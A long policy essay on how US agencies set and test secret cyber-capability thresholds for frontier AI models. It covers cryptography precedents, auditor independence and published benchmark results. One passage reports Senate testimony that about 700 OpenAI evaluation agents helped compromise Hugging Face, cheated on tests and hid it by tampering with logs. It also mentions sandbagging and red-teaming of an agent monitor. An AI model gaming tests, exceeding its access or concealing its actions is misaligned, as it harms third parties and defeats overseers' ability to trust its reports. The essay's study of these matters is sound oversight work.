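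Critics on the right and the left have concluded that the United States now has a de facto licensing system. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) made this argument in June, and an article from the left-leaning Center for American Progress made it later. (Conner also wrote the Center's article, so the two pieces shouldn't count as separate opinions.) GPT-5.6 and the export controls are decent evidence for the claim, but neither shows that a classified score decided anything. The companies seem to be responding to officials' requests because they remember what happened to Anthropic.

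### The argument for secrecy

Security agencies may be the right people to set the threshold. They are well placed to define the threat model because they know which attackers exist and what those attackers find difficult. The NSA studies the well-funded, highly skilled groups that most developers' thresholds leave out. It also protects military networks, so it can assess whether a model would get through defences that no company is allowed to see.

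VandeHei calls the NSA the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test the best models by attacking them. That is probably too strong, since NIST's centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May, but the NSA is far larger. Tens of thousands of people work on the compound that houses its headquarters, while NIST's centre runs on about $15 million a year. Even Budd, whose letter defended the centre's right to publish, called the NSA's expertise "world-class" and wanted the two to work together.

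The agency could also build tests that nobody else can, using software flaws that have not been published. NIST could hardly justify keeping such flaws secret just for testing, but the NSA already keeps some for intelligence work, under a government process that weighs disclosure against secrecy. Using one of these in a test would add little to the existing danger, as long as the test ran on the government's own classified computers. Running it through a developer's ordinary service would record the flaw in the developer's logs.

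That condition also applies to the best-known argument for secrecy, that developers can't train a model on a test they haven't seen. Public tests do leak into training data. Suppose a model can solve 40% of new tasks but has already seen the answers to a fifth of a public test. It gets that fifth right and solves 40% of the rest, so it scores 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.4, or 52%. If the threshold were 50%, the leak alone would move the model into the higher tier. A developer that wanted a low score could instead train the model to fail that kind of task while leaving the underlying ability intact. Secret tasks make both harder. But every test run through a company's servers gives the company the questions, so the NSA would need either fresh tasks each time or a copy of the model.

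Supporters of secrecy also say that a public threshold would show adversaries what to aim for. This is convincing when the threshold involves a specific target. Publishing a test of whether a model could defeat a particular defence, for example, would reveal that the government worries about that defence. The argument is much less convincing for a general level of ability, because a rival laboratory that wants a powerful hacking model will make it as powerful as it can, wherever the government sets the threshold. OpenAI has already disclosed that Astra built a working attack on an operating system in 12 hours, which is more informative than a percentage.

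The House Republican Policy Committee (2026) describes the benefit of the order more modestly, as an "early look" that makes the government more aware of security risks. For that purpose, the government needs access and competent testers but hardly needs a threshold. It could get the access and testers without keeping the rules from the companies that are supposed to follow them.

### Planning around a hidden line

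A developer decides on training runs, safeguards and launch dates months ahead. Under the order, it can ask whether a model qualifies, but it can't work out the answer beforehand. A careful company would have to leave room in its schedule for up to 30 days of government access whenever a model might be near the threshold, and would sometimes delay a model that turned out not to qualify.

Companies that submit many models can also estimate a hidden threshold from the results. Suppose a developer submits three models over a year, which score 40, 55 and 70 on its own internal test, and the government designates only the last. The developer can infer that the threshold falls between 55 and 70 on that test. A few more submissions would give it a fairly good estimate, while a newcomer with one model would know very little.

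*A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) makes a similar objection to the unpublished framework. The companies that have read it are large, and open-source developers were mostly left out of the preview. A coalition from the left and right wants the White House to publish the framework. Publishing it would remove part of the large companies' advantage without revealing any classified tasks, and the White House has given no good public reason for withholding it.

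### Errors that nobody can see

Cyber tests contain ordinary mistakes, and outsiders or a second look catch many of them, as happened with GPT-5's looked-up answers and Astra's first browser attack. A classified test can contain the same mistakes, but far fewer people can notice them.

The number of attempts a model gets in testing can by itself decide whether it crosses a threshold. If the NSA allowed one attempt where a real attacker would have hundreds, it could approve a dangerous model, and the first outsiders to learn of the mistake might be the victims. If it allowed a hundred attempts where an attacker would get one, it could hold back a useful defensive tool, and the developer would have little basis for an appeal. Cleared members of Congress could ask about the number, but they would have to know to ask, and few have the staff to check the answer.

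The Congressional Research Service points out that the system could also miss dangerous models if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short. The public can't judge whether the criteria are too narrow because it can't see them.

The NSA also sets the standard, applies it and uses the models. The New York Times, as cited by Defense One, reported that the agency is already trying out versions of Mythos to test the defences of American military networks and to find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones. Under a national security memorandum of 5 June, the agencies are to make the most advanced models available to their staff. A low threshold would give the NSA more models before anyone else got them. This doesn't show that the agency has set the threshold low, but it is a reason to let somebody else check.

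Anthropic is also in an awkward position, because the NSA is part of the Defense Department, which has labelled the company a supply-chain risk and is fighting it in court. An NSA official could still designate Anthropic's next model on the merits, but would find it hard to prove that the decision was fair.

### Three precedents from cryptography

For fifty years, NIST and the NSA have shared the work of writing the encryption standards that protect American data. The results have been mixed, encouraging supporters of the NSA's role and alarming its critics.

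In 1973 the National Bureau of Standards, as NIST was then called, asked for an encryption method that anyone could use. IBM submitted one, and the Bureau, which had few cryptographers, turned to the NSA to evaluate it. The Bureau published the result in 1977 as the Data Encryption Standard, or DES. Critics noticed that the key, the secret number used to encrypt and decrypt a message, was only 56 bits long. They also noticed that neither IBM nor the government would explain the design of the S-boxes, the tables that scramble the data. Some people suspected a hidden weakness in the tables.

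The critics were wrong about the tables in DES. In 1990 two Israeli cryptographers, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, published a powerful attack on ciphers of this kind and found that DES resisted it remarkably well. In 1994 Don Coppersmith, one of IBM's designers, explained that IBM had known about the attack since 1974 and had built the tables to withstand it. IBM kept quiet after discussions with the NSA because publication would have helped other countries. A Senate inquiry had found in 1978 that the NSA indirectly assisted with the tables.

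The critics were right about the key. According to a declassified NSA history, the agency tried to persuade IBM to cut it from 64 bits to 48, and the two settled on 56. Each bit removed halves the number of keys an attacker has to try, so the cut to 56 made the search 256 times easier, and a cut to 48 would have made it 256 times easier again. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, two of the founders of modern cryptography, calculated in 1977 that a $20 million machine could find a key in about a day. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for under $250,000 that found one in 56 hours.

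So one agency strengthened the standard against everybody else and pushed for a weakness that it was unusually well equipped to exploit. Outsiders could argue about the key from the start because its length was public, but they didn't learn the reasons behind the tables for 17 years.

NIST held an open competition for the replacement. It announced its plans in January 1997, accepted 15 designs from around the world, and invited cryptographers, including the competitors, to attack them in public. The NSA advised NIST and tested how the finalists performed in hardware, but NIST chose the winner, a Belgian design, and published it as the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) in November 2001. In 2003 the US government approved AES for protecting secrets up to the top secret level, so the open process had produced a standard good enough for the NSA's own customers.

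In 2006 NIST made a serious mistake in a standard for generating random numbers, which encryption needs to make keys that nobody can guess. One of the standard's four methods, Dual_EC_DRBG, came from the NSA, which also supplied the two fixed points on an elliptic curve, P and Q, that the method uses.

The generator keeps a secret number. In each round it uses the point P to turn that number into a new one, *t*, then multiplies the point Q by *t* and outputs most of the x-coordinate of the result. If whoever chose P and Q knows a number *d* for which P = *d*Q, that person can take one output, guess the 16 missing bits (at most 65,536 possibilities), and recover the point *t*Q. Multiplying it by *d* gives *t*P, whose x-coordinate is the generator's next secret number, so that person can predict every later output.

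Two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, pointed this out at a conference in 2007. They could show that such a *d* must exist, though not that anyone had it. NIST left the generator in place for six more years. In September 2013 newspapers reported, citing documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the NSA had engineered the weakness. NIST advised against the generator within days and removed it in 2014. People other than a backdoor's builders may also be able to exploit it. In 2015 the network equipment maker Juniper disclosed unauthorised code in its firewalls, and researchers found that somebody had swapped in a different Q.

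The review that followed is the most useful part for anyone designing an AI test. A panel of outside experts, including the cryptographer Ron Rivest, told NIST in 2014 to hire more cryptographers and work more openly. The panel said NIST could keep asking the NSA for advice but had to be able to judge and reject it.

### What carries over to AI tests

Executive Order 14409 reverses the roles of NIST and the NSA. The NSA's director makes the determination, and NIST can advise only on the design. In 1984 President Reagan similarly gave the NSA a leading part in protecting sensitive but unclassified computer systems. Congress then passed the Computer Security Act of 1987, which put the civilian standards agency in charge of standards for such systems, with the NSA as its adviser. The act doesn't settle who tests commercial AI models, which aren't federal computer systems, but Congress did choose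 the civilian agency after seeing the NSA in the leading role.

Unlike a cipher, a test can't be completely public, and this difference favours the NSA more than any other. Cryptographers assume that the enemy knows everything about a system except the key, so publishing AES helped people check it without making it easier to break. Publishing a set of hacking tasks makes them useless as a test. But this is an argument for hiding only the tasks, which are rather like a key because they are secret and replaceable. The method is more like the cipher. The NSA could announce that a model is covered if it breaks into three of five targets within 24 hours, with ten attempts at each and a stated computing budget, without naming the targets. Developers could plan around that threshold, researchers could criticise it, and an adversary would learn very little. The Federation of American Scientists'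 *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) likewise objects to taking AI's high-stakes outputs on "institutional faith" instead of verifiable evidence.

Publishing the Dual_EC_DRBG standard did not get its problem fixed quickly, which is a fair reason not to expect too much from openness. But Shumow and Ferguson found the problem about a year after publication because they could read the standard, and outside researchers could not do the same with a classified threshold.

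The NSA had an obvious use for weak encryption, but it gains nothing from a test that misses a model able to attack the networks it defends. It would instead be tempted to keep strong models for itself, or to steer research away from things it would rather handle alone. Something like this may already have happened. VandeHei reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the government they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption, and that the administration asked them to pause. DiMolfetta (2026) followed up two days later in *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*, but the agency didn't say whether it had made such a request.

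The request for a pause could have been sensible. Intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work, and the NSA soon issued a public warning and guidance on moving to newer encryption. But the NSA breaks codes as well as protecting them, so the request could also have been made for a worse reason, such as preserving the agency's ability to break codes, and the public has no way to tell which it was.

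The comparison with AES fails because that competition took almost five years, and by then any cyber threshold would be useless. An encryption standard also has to be right for decades because it is built into millions of products, while the NSA can replace a bad set of tasks next month. An open process for AI would therefore have to cover only the rules on attempts, budgets and scoring, which change slowly, and NIST's usual 60 days of public comment would be enough for those. The NSA could keep changing the secret tasks in the meantime.

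## The case for separating standard writer, tester and auditor

Executive Order 14409 gives the NSA's director a part in writing the test and the final say on which models exceed the threshold. OpenAI did much the same for GPT-6 Astra under its own framework. Some critics think the same body should not write the standard, run the test, decide the tier and also enforce the consequence. They also want an auditor to check whether everyone followed the rules.

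Separating the roles is useful even if everyone is honest. Suppose a standard covers any model that breaks into three of five targets within 24 hours. A model gets into its third target after 25 hours, having lost one hour to a server failure. If the office that wrote the rule also runs the test, it can decide whether the lost hour counts, and nobody outside will know that the question came up. A separate tester would have to report the 25 hours and the server failure, and let someone else rule on them.

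### The Federation of American Scientists' proposal

In a memo published on 9 October 2026, the Federation of American Scientists, a science policy group, proposed moving one job under the order, running the test, to federally funded research and development centres. Universities or nonprofits usually run these centres, which work for the government under long-term contracts. The memo names four: MITRE's National Security Engineering Center, the Center for Communications and Computing at the Institute for Defense Analyses, MIT Lincoln Laboratory, and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. They already do classified work on secure computers. Their contracts restrict outside work, so an AI developer can't become an important customer of the laboratory that tests its models.

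The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026) reproduces the memo and its five steps. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA would write the classified benchmarks, as they do now. When a developer volunteered a model, the Defense Department would issue a task order to one of the centres, and the developer would give that centre access directly. The centre would test the model on isolated computers and keep the full logs. It would then send the department a classified report on its methods, its results and the model's limitations. The report would include one of three verdicts for each standard: "exceeds threshold", "undetermined" or "does not exceed threshold". The NSA's director would make the final decision.

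The "undetermined" verdict is a good idea, and centres would probably need it often. Suppose the threshold is success on 50% of tasks, and a model solves 11 of 20, or 55%. The 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 34% to 74%, so the model could be on either side of the threshold. If it kept solving 55%, the centre would need roughly 380 tasks for the whole interval to be above 50%. Nobody has 380 tasks like the browser attack that took Astra 41 hours. The memo doesn't say what the director should do with an undetermined model, so the director, whose discretion the plan is supposed to limit, would decide the closest cases.

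The memo's second proposal is that NIST consult the NSA and CISA, take public comment, and then publish criteria for the "trusted partners" who get early access. A partner would need a specific infrastructure job for the model, enough security to protect it, and a willingness to log its use. The public benefit would also have to match the partner's commercial advantage, which would be hard to measure. Partners could have a business relationship with the developer, but they couldn't be chosen because of it.

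CISA's Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, which began in 2021, shows why criteria matter. It never published clear criteria for membership, and its first members were mostly large cloud and security companies. CISA's own advisory committee later told it to explain how to join. Writing criteria for the AI programme would cost about $2.5 million at first and less than $1 million a year after that. This work doesn't require classified information, so the government could adopt the proposal even if it rejected the rest of the memo.

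The testing would cost more. The memo suggests, in what it describes as rough figures, $30 million to $75 million in the first year and $20 million to $50 million a year after that, for 15 to 30 evaluations annually. After the first year, that is about $0.7 million to $3.3 million per evaluation. The work would need 38 to 58 staff, less than 1% of the 6,053 staff-years that Congress lets the Defense Department buy from such centres each year.

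The memo argues against using NIST's own testing centre because the centre has too little money and the agencies behind the order work under heavy classification. Neither reason is very strong. By the Institute for Progress's estimate, the centre's present budget plus the memo's upper figure for the first year would be enough to equip it fully, and the centre's agreements with developers already allow some classified testing. A better reason, which the memo doesn't give, is that the centre has been under political pressure this year, and a laboratory with a long-term contract might be harder to disrupt.

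### What FedRAMP separates

The memo's model is FedRAMP, the federal programme that checks the security of cloud services before agencies use them. NIST does most of the writing, since the requirements draw on a catalogue of security controls that it maintains. An accredited private assessor tests the service and writes a report, and an official at the agency decides whether to accept the risk.

The Federation's plan copies only part of this. An outside laboratory would run the tests, but the NSA would still help write the benchmarks and make the decision. The laboratory wouldn't be very independent, either. The Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would commission and pay for the tests, and the NSA sponsors the centre at the Institute for Defense Analyses. A laboratory that thought the NSA had designed a bad benchmark would have to say so to its own customer. The memo concedes that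 the centres are "not perfectly insulated", but argues that they would still be a significant improvement, which seems right.

If the Commerce Department commissioned the tests and the NSA kept the final decision, the tester would no longer depend on the department that decides. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* proposes a centre of the same kind under Commerce to develop methods and benchmarks for measuring AI. NIST, which is part of Commerce, already sponsors one such centre for cybersecurity, run by MITRE.

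The Federation's plan handles payment better than FedRAMP, where the cloud provider hires and pays its own assessor. But FedRAMP has an advantage that would be hard to copy. The official who accepts a cloud service's risk works for the agency that will suffer if the service fails, whereas the NSA's director would decide on risks that fall mostly on other people.

### From the Orange Book to the Common Criteria

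The government has dealt with this before in ordinary computer security. In 1983 the Defense Department's Computer Security Center, part of the NSA, published criteria for judging whether a computer system could protect secrets, known as the Orange Book after its cover. Its seven classes, from lowest to highest, were D, C1, C2, B1, B2, B3 and A1. A C2 system had to identify each user and record what they did. A B1 system also had to label information by sensitivity and control access accordingly. For A1, the developer needed a mathematical specification of the design and a proof that it enforced the security policy.

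The NSA evaluated products free of charge. It wrote the standard, ran the tests and decided the ratings, much as it could under the 2026 order. But the standard, the Orange Book, was public, so a company could read the requirements for a B2 rating and build to them.

Evaluations were still slow. They commonly took two years or more, and by then the company was often selling a newer, unrated version. The government had a limited number of evaluators, and it was paying for work that mostly benefited computer companies. Digital Equipment Corporation spent much of the 1980s building a system meant to earn an A1 rating, then cancelled it in 1990, before release, partly because it doubted that enough customers would buy it.

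The classes also bundled features in a way that suited military secrecy. A bank might care more about preventing tampering than about labelling documents, but the Orange Book gave it no good way to ask for that. European countries and Canada wrote their own criteria, so a company selling abroad could face several evaluations of the same product.

Six countries then merged their work into the Common Criteria, which came out in 1996 and became an international standard in 1999. The criteria separated what a product must do from how thoroughly someone had checked it. A document called a protection profile describes the threats and necessary features for a type of product, such as a firewall. Seven assurance levels, EAL1 to EAL7, describe how thorough the checking was.

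In 1997 NIST and the NSA formed a partnership to run the American scheme. NIST's accreditation programme checks that private laboratories are competent. A company pays one of these laboratories to evaluate its product, and government validators review the laboratory's work before issuing a certificate. Other member countries recognise many of these certificates, so one evaluation can serve several markets. A federal policy that took full effect in 2002 required security products used in national security systems to be evaluated, which gave companies a reason to pay.

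Private laboratories added capacity, but they didn't make evaluation quick or cheap. A mid-level evaluation, EAL4, typically took one to two years and could cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Government validation, the final step, remained a bottleneck. The Government Accountability Office found in 2006 that the scheme had too few validators and no good measure of its effectiveness.

Windows 2000 shows a worse problem. Microsoft released it in February 2000, and it received an EAL4 certificate in October 2002. Ten months later, the Blaster worm spread through a flaw in it. The certificate was accurate under the protection profile the laboratory had tested against, which assumed well-managed, non-hostile users and casual or accidental threats. Most customers had a different threat model, and separating the tester from the standard's author can't fix that mismatch.

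The American scheme later moved from general assurance levels towards narrower profiles with specific tests for each kind of product. This gave laboratories less to interpret, and evaluations became faster. The NSA now runs the scheme, although NIST still accredits the laboratories.

| | Writes the standard | Runs the test | Decides | Pays the tester |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orange Book | NSA's computer security centre | The same centre | The same centre | Government |
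| Common Criteria in the US | Member governments, with industry help on profiles | Accredited private laboratory | Government validators | Product's maker |
| FedRAMP | FedRAMP, from NIST's controls | Accredited private assessor | Agency that wants the service | Cloud provider |
| Executive Order 14409 | Treasury, NSA, CISA | Government | NSA's director | Government |
| Federation's proposal | Treasury, NSA, CISA | Federally funded research centre | NSA's director | Defense Department |

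The timing is the most worrying part of this history for AI. A two-year evaluation was bad enough for an operating system sold for several years, and it would be useless for a model that its developer replaces within months. The move to specific tests is more encouraging, because a laboratory with a precise protocol can start work without first arguing about what "hardened" means.

### Evaluators inside the companies

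Developers have meanwhile made their own arrangements with evaluators. On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that six METR employees were working in its offices with company equipment and could use its internal tools (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). The announcement, *An update on independent evaluators*, compares them to the examiners who work full-time inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

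OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

The comparison with bank examiners somewhat overstates METR's independence. Bank examiners work for the government and a bank can't ask them to leave, whereas METR has access because Anthropic invited it. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) also notes that the arrangement raises questions about independence.

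An invited evaluator can still learn a lot. On 30 September, METR's president, Chris Painter, testified to a Senate subcommittee about the breach of Hugging Face. He said policymakers need "reliable, factual information" about what people have observed AI systems doing (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports the details he gave. OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in a cybersecurity evaluation. Roughly 1,200 joined a shared message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in compromising Hugging Face. They had found ways to cheat on the tests and spent days trying to hide it, partly by interfering with logs.

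An outsider testing the finished model would have seen almost none of that. But METR could examine only what OpenAI allowed, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) calls the investigation by METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, "incomplete and limited in scope". Congress has had trouble getting answers too. OpenAI's chief executive declined to appear at the hearing chaired by Senator Josh Hawley, who had sent the company 16 written questions.

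A law could require companies to admit outside evaluators instead of leaving it to the companies to invite them. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already requires its signatories to give qualified outside evaluators adequate access, information and time, according to MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). In the United States, the proposed Great American AI Act includes independent audits, according to Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*.

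Redactions are easier to accept if readers know whether they matter. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), on a pilot covering one month at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that the companies redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions except where it notes otherwise. Every embedded evaluator could publish a similar statement. A company would find it awkward to forbid one, and readers would learn something from its absence.

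Most of this work isn't about cyber thresholds, though. METR lists October reviews of the sections on misaligned AI and automated research in Anthropic's August Risk Report. At OpenAI, one METR employee and one Redwood employee spent three weeks attacking the system that monitors the company's agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. That is a good result for six person-weeks, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether a model belongs in a cyber tier. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy also has no cyber threshold for an auditor to check a model against.

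### Who pays and who chooses

*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that METR says it takes no funding from the leading AI companies. However, METR says on its website that companies have given it free model access and tokens for its evaluations and research. AVERI, an auditing nonprofit, took no payment for its audit of Google DeepMind and refuses cash from leading AI companies and their executives, according to MINT. Such rules remove the most obvious conflict of interest, but these groups then depend on donors to fund work that the government may come to rely on.

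Personal ties are harder to avoid. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face breach is married to Paul Christiano, who later joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR says he joined after the investigation ended. An Anthropic employee left to join METR. Curi found that some White House officials and AI executives see the existing evaluators as too close to the companies. Others reply that the field has always been small and that people who have worked on these models are well placed to test them. Both sides are probably right, which is a reason to publish these ties and keep evaluators off cases where they have close ties.

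Commercial evaluators have other interests. Apollo Research is one of OpenAI's embedded assessors. Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, urged senators to support both independent evaluation throughout a model's development and stronger monitoring. The page that hosts *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate* (Hobbhahn, 2026) also advertises Watcher, an Apollo product. The advice may well be sound, but Apollo stands to gain if companies follow it.

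Letting a company choose its assessor may matter more than letting it pay the assessor, because choice can favor the company even if no assessor cheats. Suppose three equally careful assessors each independently have a 50% chance of placing a borderline model below the threshold. If the company can sound out all three before hiring one, the chance that at least one would place the model below the threshold is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%. If somebody else assigns the assessor, the chance stays at 50%.

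*We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), a Federation of American Scientists memo by Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, collect fees from the industry and assign an auditor to each audit. The plan's main weakness is that the fees would be opt-in, so a developer that expected a bad result could stay out. The memo argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have reduced federal agencies' independence. The clearinghouse would operate under direct government oversight, so it might face some of the same pressure.

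### What qualifies an assessor

The White House accord of September 2026 calls for outside auditors or evaluators but sets no qualifications for them. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls this a critical gap and wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts, published methods and independent quality review, with accreditation where appropriate. Avani Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, so stricter rules would bring the company business and might keep out cheaper competitors.

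The argument is still a good one. Desai points out that if a firm helped design the safeguards it now reviews, its objectivity deserves scrutiny. Narrow reviews can also mislead, because customers may take a favourable report on two safeguards as approval of the whole system. Desai also distinguishes technical evaluators, who understand how models behave, from assurance professionals, who know how to examine records and internal controls, and says that neither background qualifies someone for everything. In a cyber evaluation, an accountant could confirm that a model got the ten attempts the developer had promised in its policy, but probably couldn't tell whether a better prompt would have produced a working exploit.

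An independent assessor also needs independent methods. The Frontier Model Forum's *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) distinguishes assessors who supply extra staff and capacity from those who test a developer's claims with their own methods. Suppose a developer's test misses one dangerous model in ten, and an outsider's misses one in five. If the two tests fail for unrelated reasons, only one dangerous model in fifty gets past both. If the outsider reuses the developer's tasks, its test could easily miss every model the developer's test missed, and would then add reassurance without catching any more dangerous models.

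Access doesn't solve this, as Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* warned in September 2026. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) goes further and thinks talk of "auditing" is premature, because companies don't make standard claims about loss-of-control risk that an auditor could verify. Cyber capability is easier to check, but an auditor asked to verify that Astra could attack "many" hardened systems would have much the same problem.

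The most useful qualification for a cyber tester would be a practical exam. NIST's testing centre could give every candidate laboratory the same model, one whose ability it had already measured thoroughly. If the model can solve 60% of a set of tasks and a laboratory gets it to solve only 35%, that laboratory shouldn't declare other models safe. The testing centre would have to repeat the exam with newer models, because a laboratory that was good at elicitation last year may have fallen behind.

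### Experts and delay

There may not be enough people to fill all these roles. The Federation's plan needs 20 to 30 full-time staff to run the evaluations, and companies, government agencies and the private laboratories all want the same people. Outside auditing also needs data and computing power that private companies largely control, according to Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*. Khan suggests that, with only about five leading developers, government assessors could be faster and more independent than private ones, but leaves that choice to policymakers.

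The best objection to splitting the work too finely is that separate bodies to write the tasks, run them and audit the results would each need at least a few people who can recognise a good exploit. The auditor can get by with fewer than the writer or tester if the tester keeps complete logs, because reading a record takes less skill than producing the result. The decision-maker also needs enough expertise to reject bad advice, as the panel that reviewed NIST's random-number mistake recommended in 2014.

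The other drawback is delay. The Federation admits that an outside assessor would add time for coordination but doesn't estimate how much. If issuing a task order and setting up access took ten of the order's 30 days, the centre would have 20 left to test, and a laboratory that ran short of time would tend to underestimate what the model can do. The Defense Department could avoid most of the delay by signing a standing contract and arranging access before a model is ready.

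Late changes to a model are harder to plan for. In April 2026, OpenAI changed the safeguards on GPT-5.5 to address a problem and says its own outside testing campaigns confirmed the fix. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that UK AISI couldn't properly test the final configuration. A second full evaluation would have been a poor use of time, because changing a model's safeguards needn't change its underlying capability. A tester could measure that capability early, with the safeguards off, and retest only the safeguards just before release. The second test might take days, but the developer would have to stop changing the safeguards while it ran.

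## Can public bodies measure cyber capability as well as developers?

Separating the roles works only if someone outside the companies can test models well. Developers have the unfinished models, the usage logs and the engineers who are best at elicitation, so they may well produce the best measurements. But government testers can run the same test on every company's model, and in 2026 they published enough results for outsiders to judge their work.

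Public bodies have measured cyber capability well in the models they could access. But most of their tests used simulated networks and known vulnerabilities, while OpenAI has had a model attack a current browser and operating system.

### UK AISI's test of Claude Mythos

In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, each model got five attempts at the harder capture-the-flag tasks, with up to 50 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) per attempt. Mythos Preview solved the expert-level tasks 73% of the time. Before April 2025, no model could solve any of them.

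The other kind of test was a cyber range called The Last Ones, in which a model has to take over a simulated company network in 32 steps. AISI thinks this would take a human expert about 20 hours. With 100 million tokens per attempt, Mythos Preview took over the network in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16.

Mythos Preview never finished a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial site. AISI pointed out that the score alone didn't show that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems, because it got stuck in the ordinary office systems that came before them.

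AISI also acknowledged that the ranges had no active defenders or defensive tools, and that the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. It therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access, but declined to say whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

Ten attempts is also a small sample. Three successes in ten are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65% (95% confidence interval). A month later, AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which solved The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). The newer version may well be better, but the change from three to six could easily be luck, and a 50% threshold on The Last Ones would still have put the two versions in different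 tiers.

### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. A week later, UK AISI and CAISSI (then called CAISI) published a joint assessment. Their main test was ExploitBench, the Carnegie Mellon benchmark of 41 flaws in Chrome's V8 engine (CAISI, 2026). OpenAI later used the same benchmark on GPT-6 Astra. For each flaw, a model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, then builds the most powerful attack it can. It can earn up to 16 flags, starting with reaching the faulty code and ending with running code of its choice.

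Kimi K3 scored 32%, and GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model of the previous month, scored 24%. The leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3 failed to run its own code on any of the 41 flaws, while the leading models did so on an average of 20. On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading models and 11 for GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 finished the range in one of ten attempts.

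The two institutes drew 95% confidence intervals around their ExploitBench scores, and most system cards would be better if they did the same. The way Moonshot hosted Kimi K3 limited which tests the institutes could run, so their estimate of its overall cyber ability comes from this one benchmark and therefore has a wider interval than those for other models. Even the score of zero full exploits is uncertain. A model with an 8% chance of a full exploit on each flaw would still score 0 out of 41 about 3% of the time, and an 8% success rate might be enough for an attacker who could try hundreds of flaws.

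Earlier that month, CAISI, working on its own, had tested GLM-5.2, a model made by the Chinese company Z.ai. Its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) compares the model with three American models on ExploitBench and on CTF-Archive, a set of 285 difficult capture-the-flag puzzles. The figures are percentages with standard errors.

| Model | ExploitBench, flags earned | CTF-Archive, puzzles solved |
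|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57.2 ± 1.1 | 65.6 ± 2.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7 ± 1.1 | 70.5 ± 2.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1 ± 1.1 | 48.4 ± 3.0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4 ± 0.9 | 39.3 ± 2.9 |

Each model could send up to 300 messages per flaw on ExploitBench. On CTF-Archive it had a million weighted tokens, which count everything the model writes but only a fraction of what it reads. CAISI had the filters around the American models switched off, but the models kept any tendency to refuse that they had learned in training. It ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and checked the installation by reproducing two of Z.ai's published scores in science and mathematics. Z.ai had published no cyber results, so CAISI supplied information that the developer hadn't.

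The table also helps with the argument over whether Anthropic exaggerated Mythos's cyber capabilities. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) recounts that some sceptics pointed to GPT-5.5 matching Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. CAISI's results partly support both sides. The two models are within the margin of error of each other on its puzzles, but Mythos Preview is well ahead at building exploits. It took CAISI, which has no model to sell, to run both tests on both models.

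To compare models that took different tests, CAISI uses item response theory, a method from exam design that gives every model an ability, θ, and every task a difficulty, δ, and estimates both from all the recorded successes and failures. The chance that a model solves a task is 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)), which is 50% when ability and difficulty are equal. On CAISI's scale, an extra 400 points of ability multiplies the odds of success by ten, which would raise a 50% chance to 91%. This could be very useful for a standard, because a capability tier could keep its meaning when testers replaced the tasks. But the method assumes cyber ability is a single thing, and the comparison between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 suggests it isn't.

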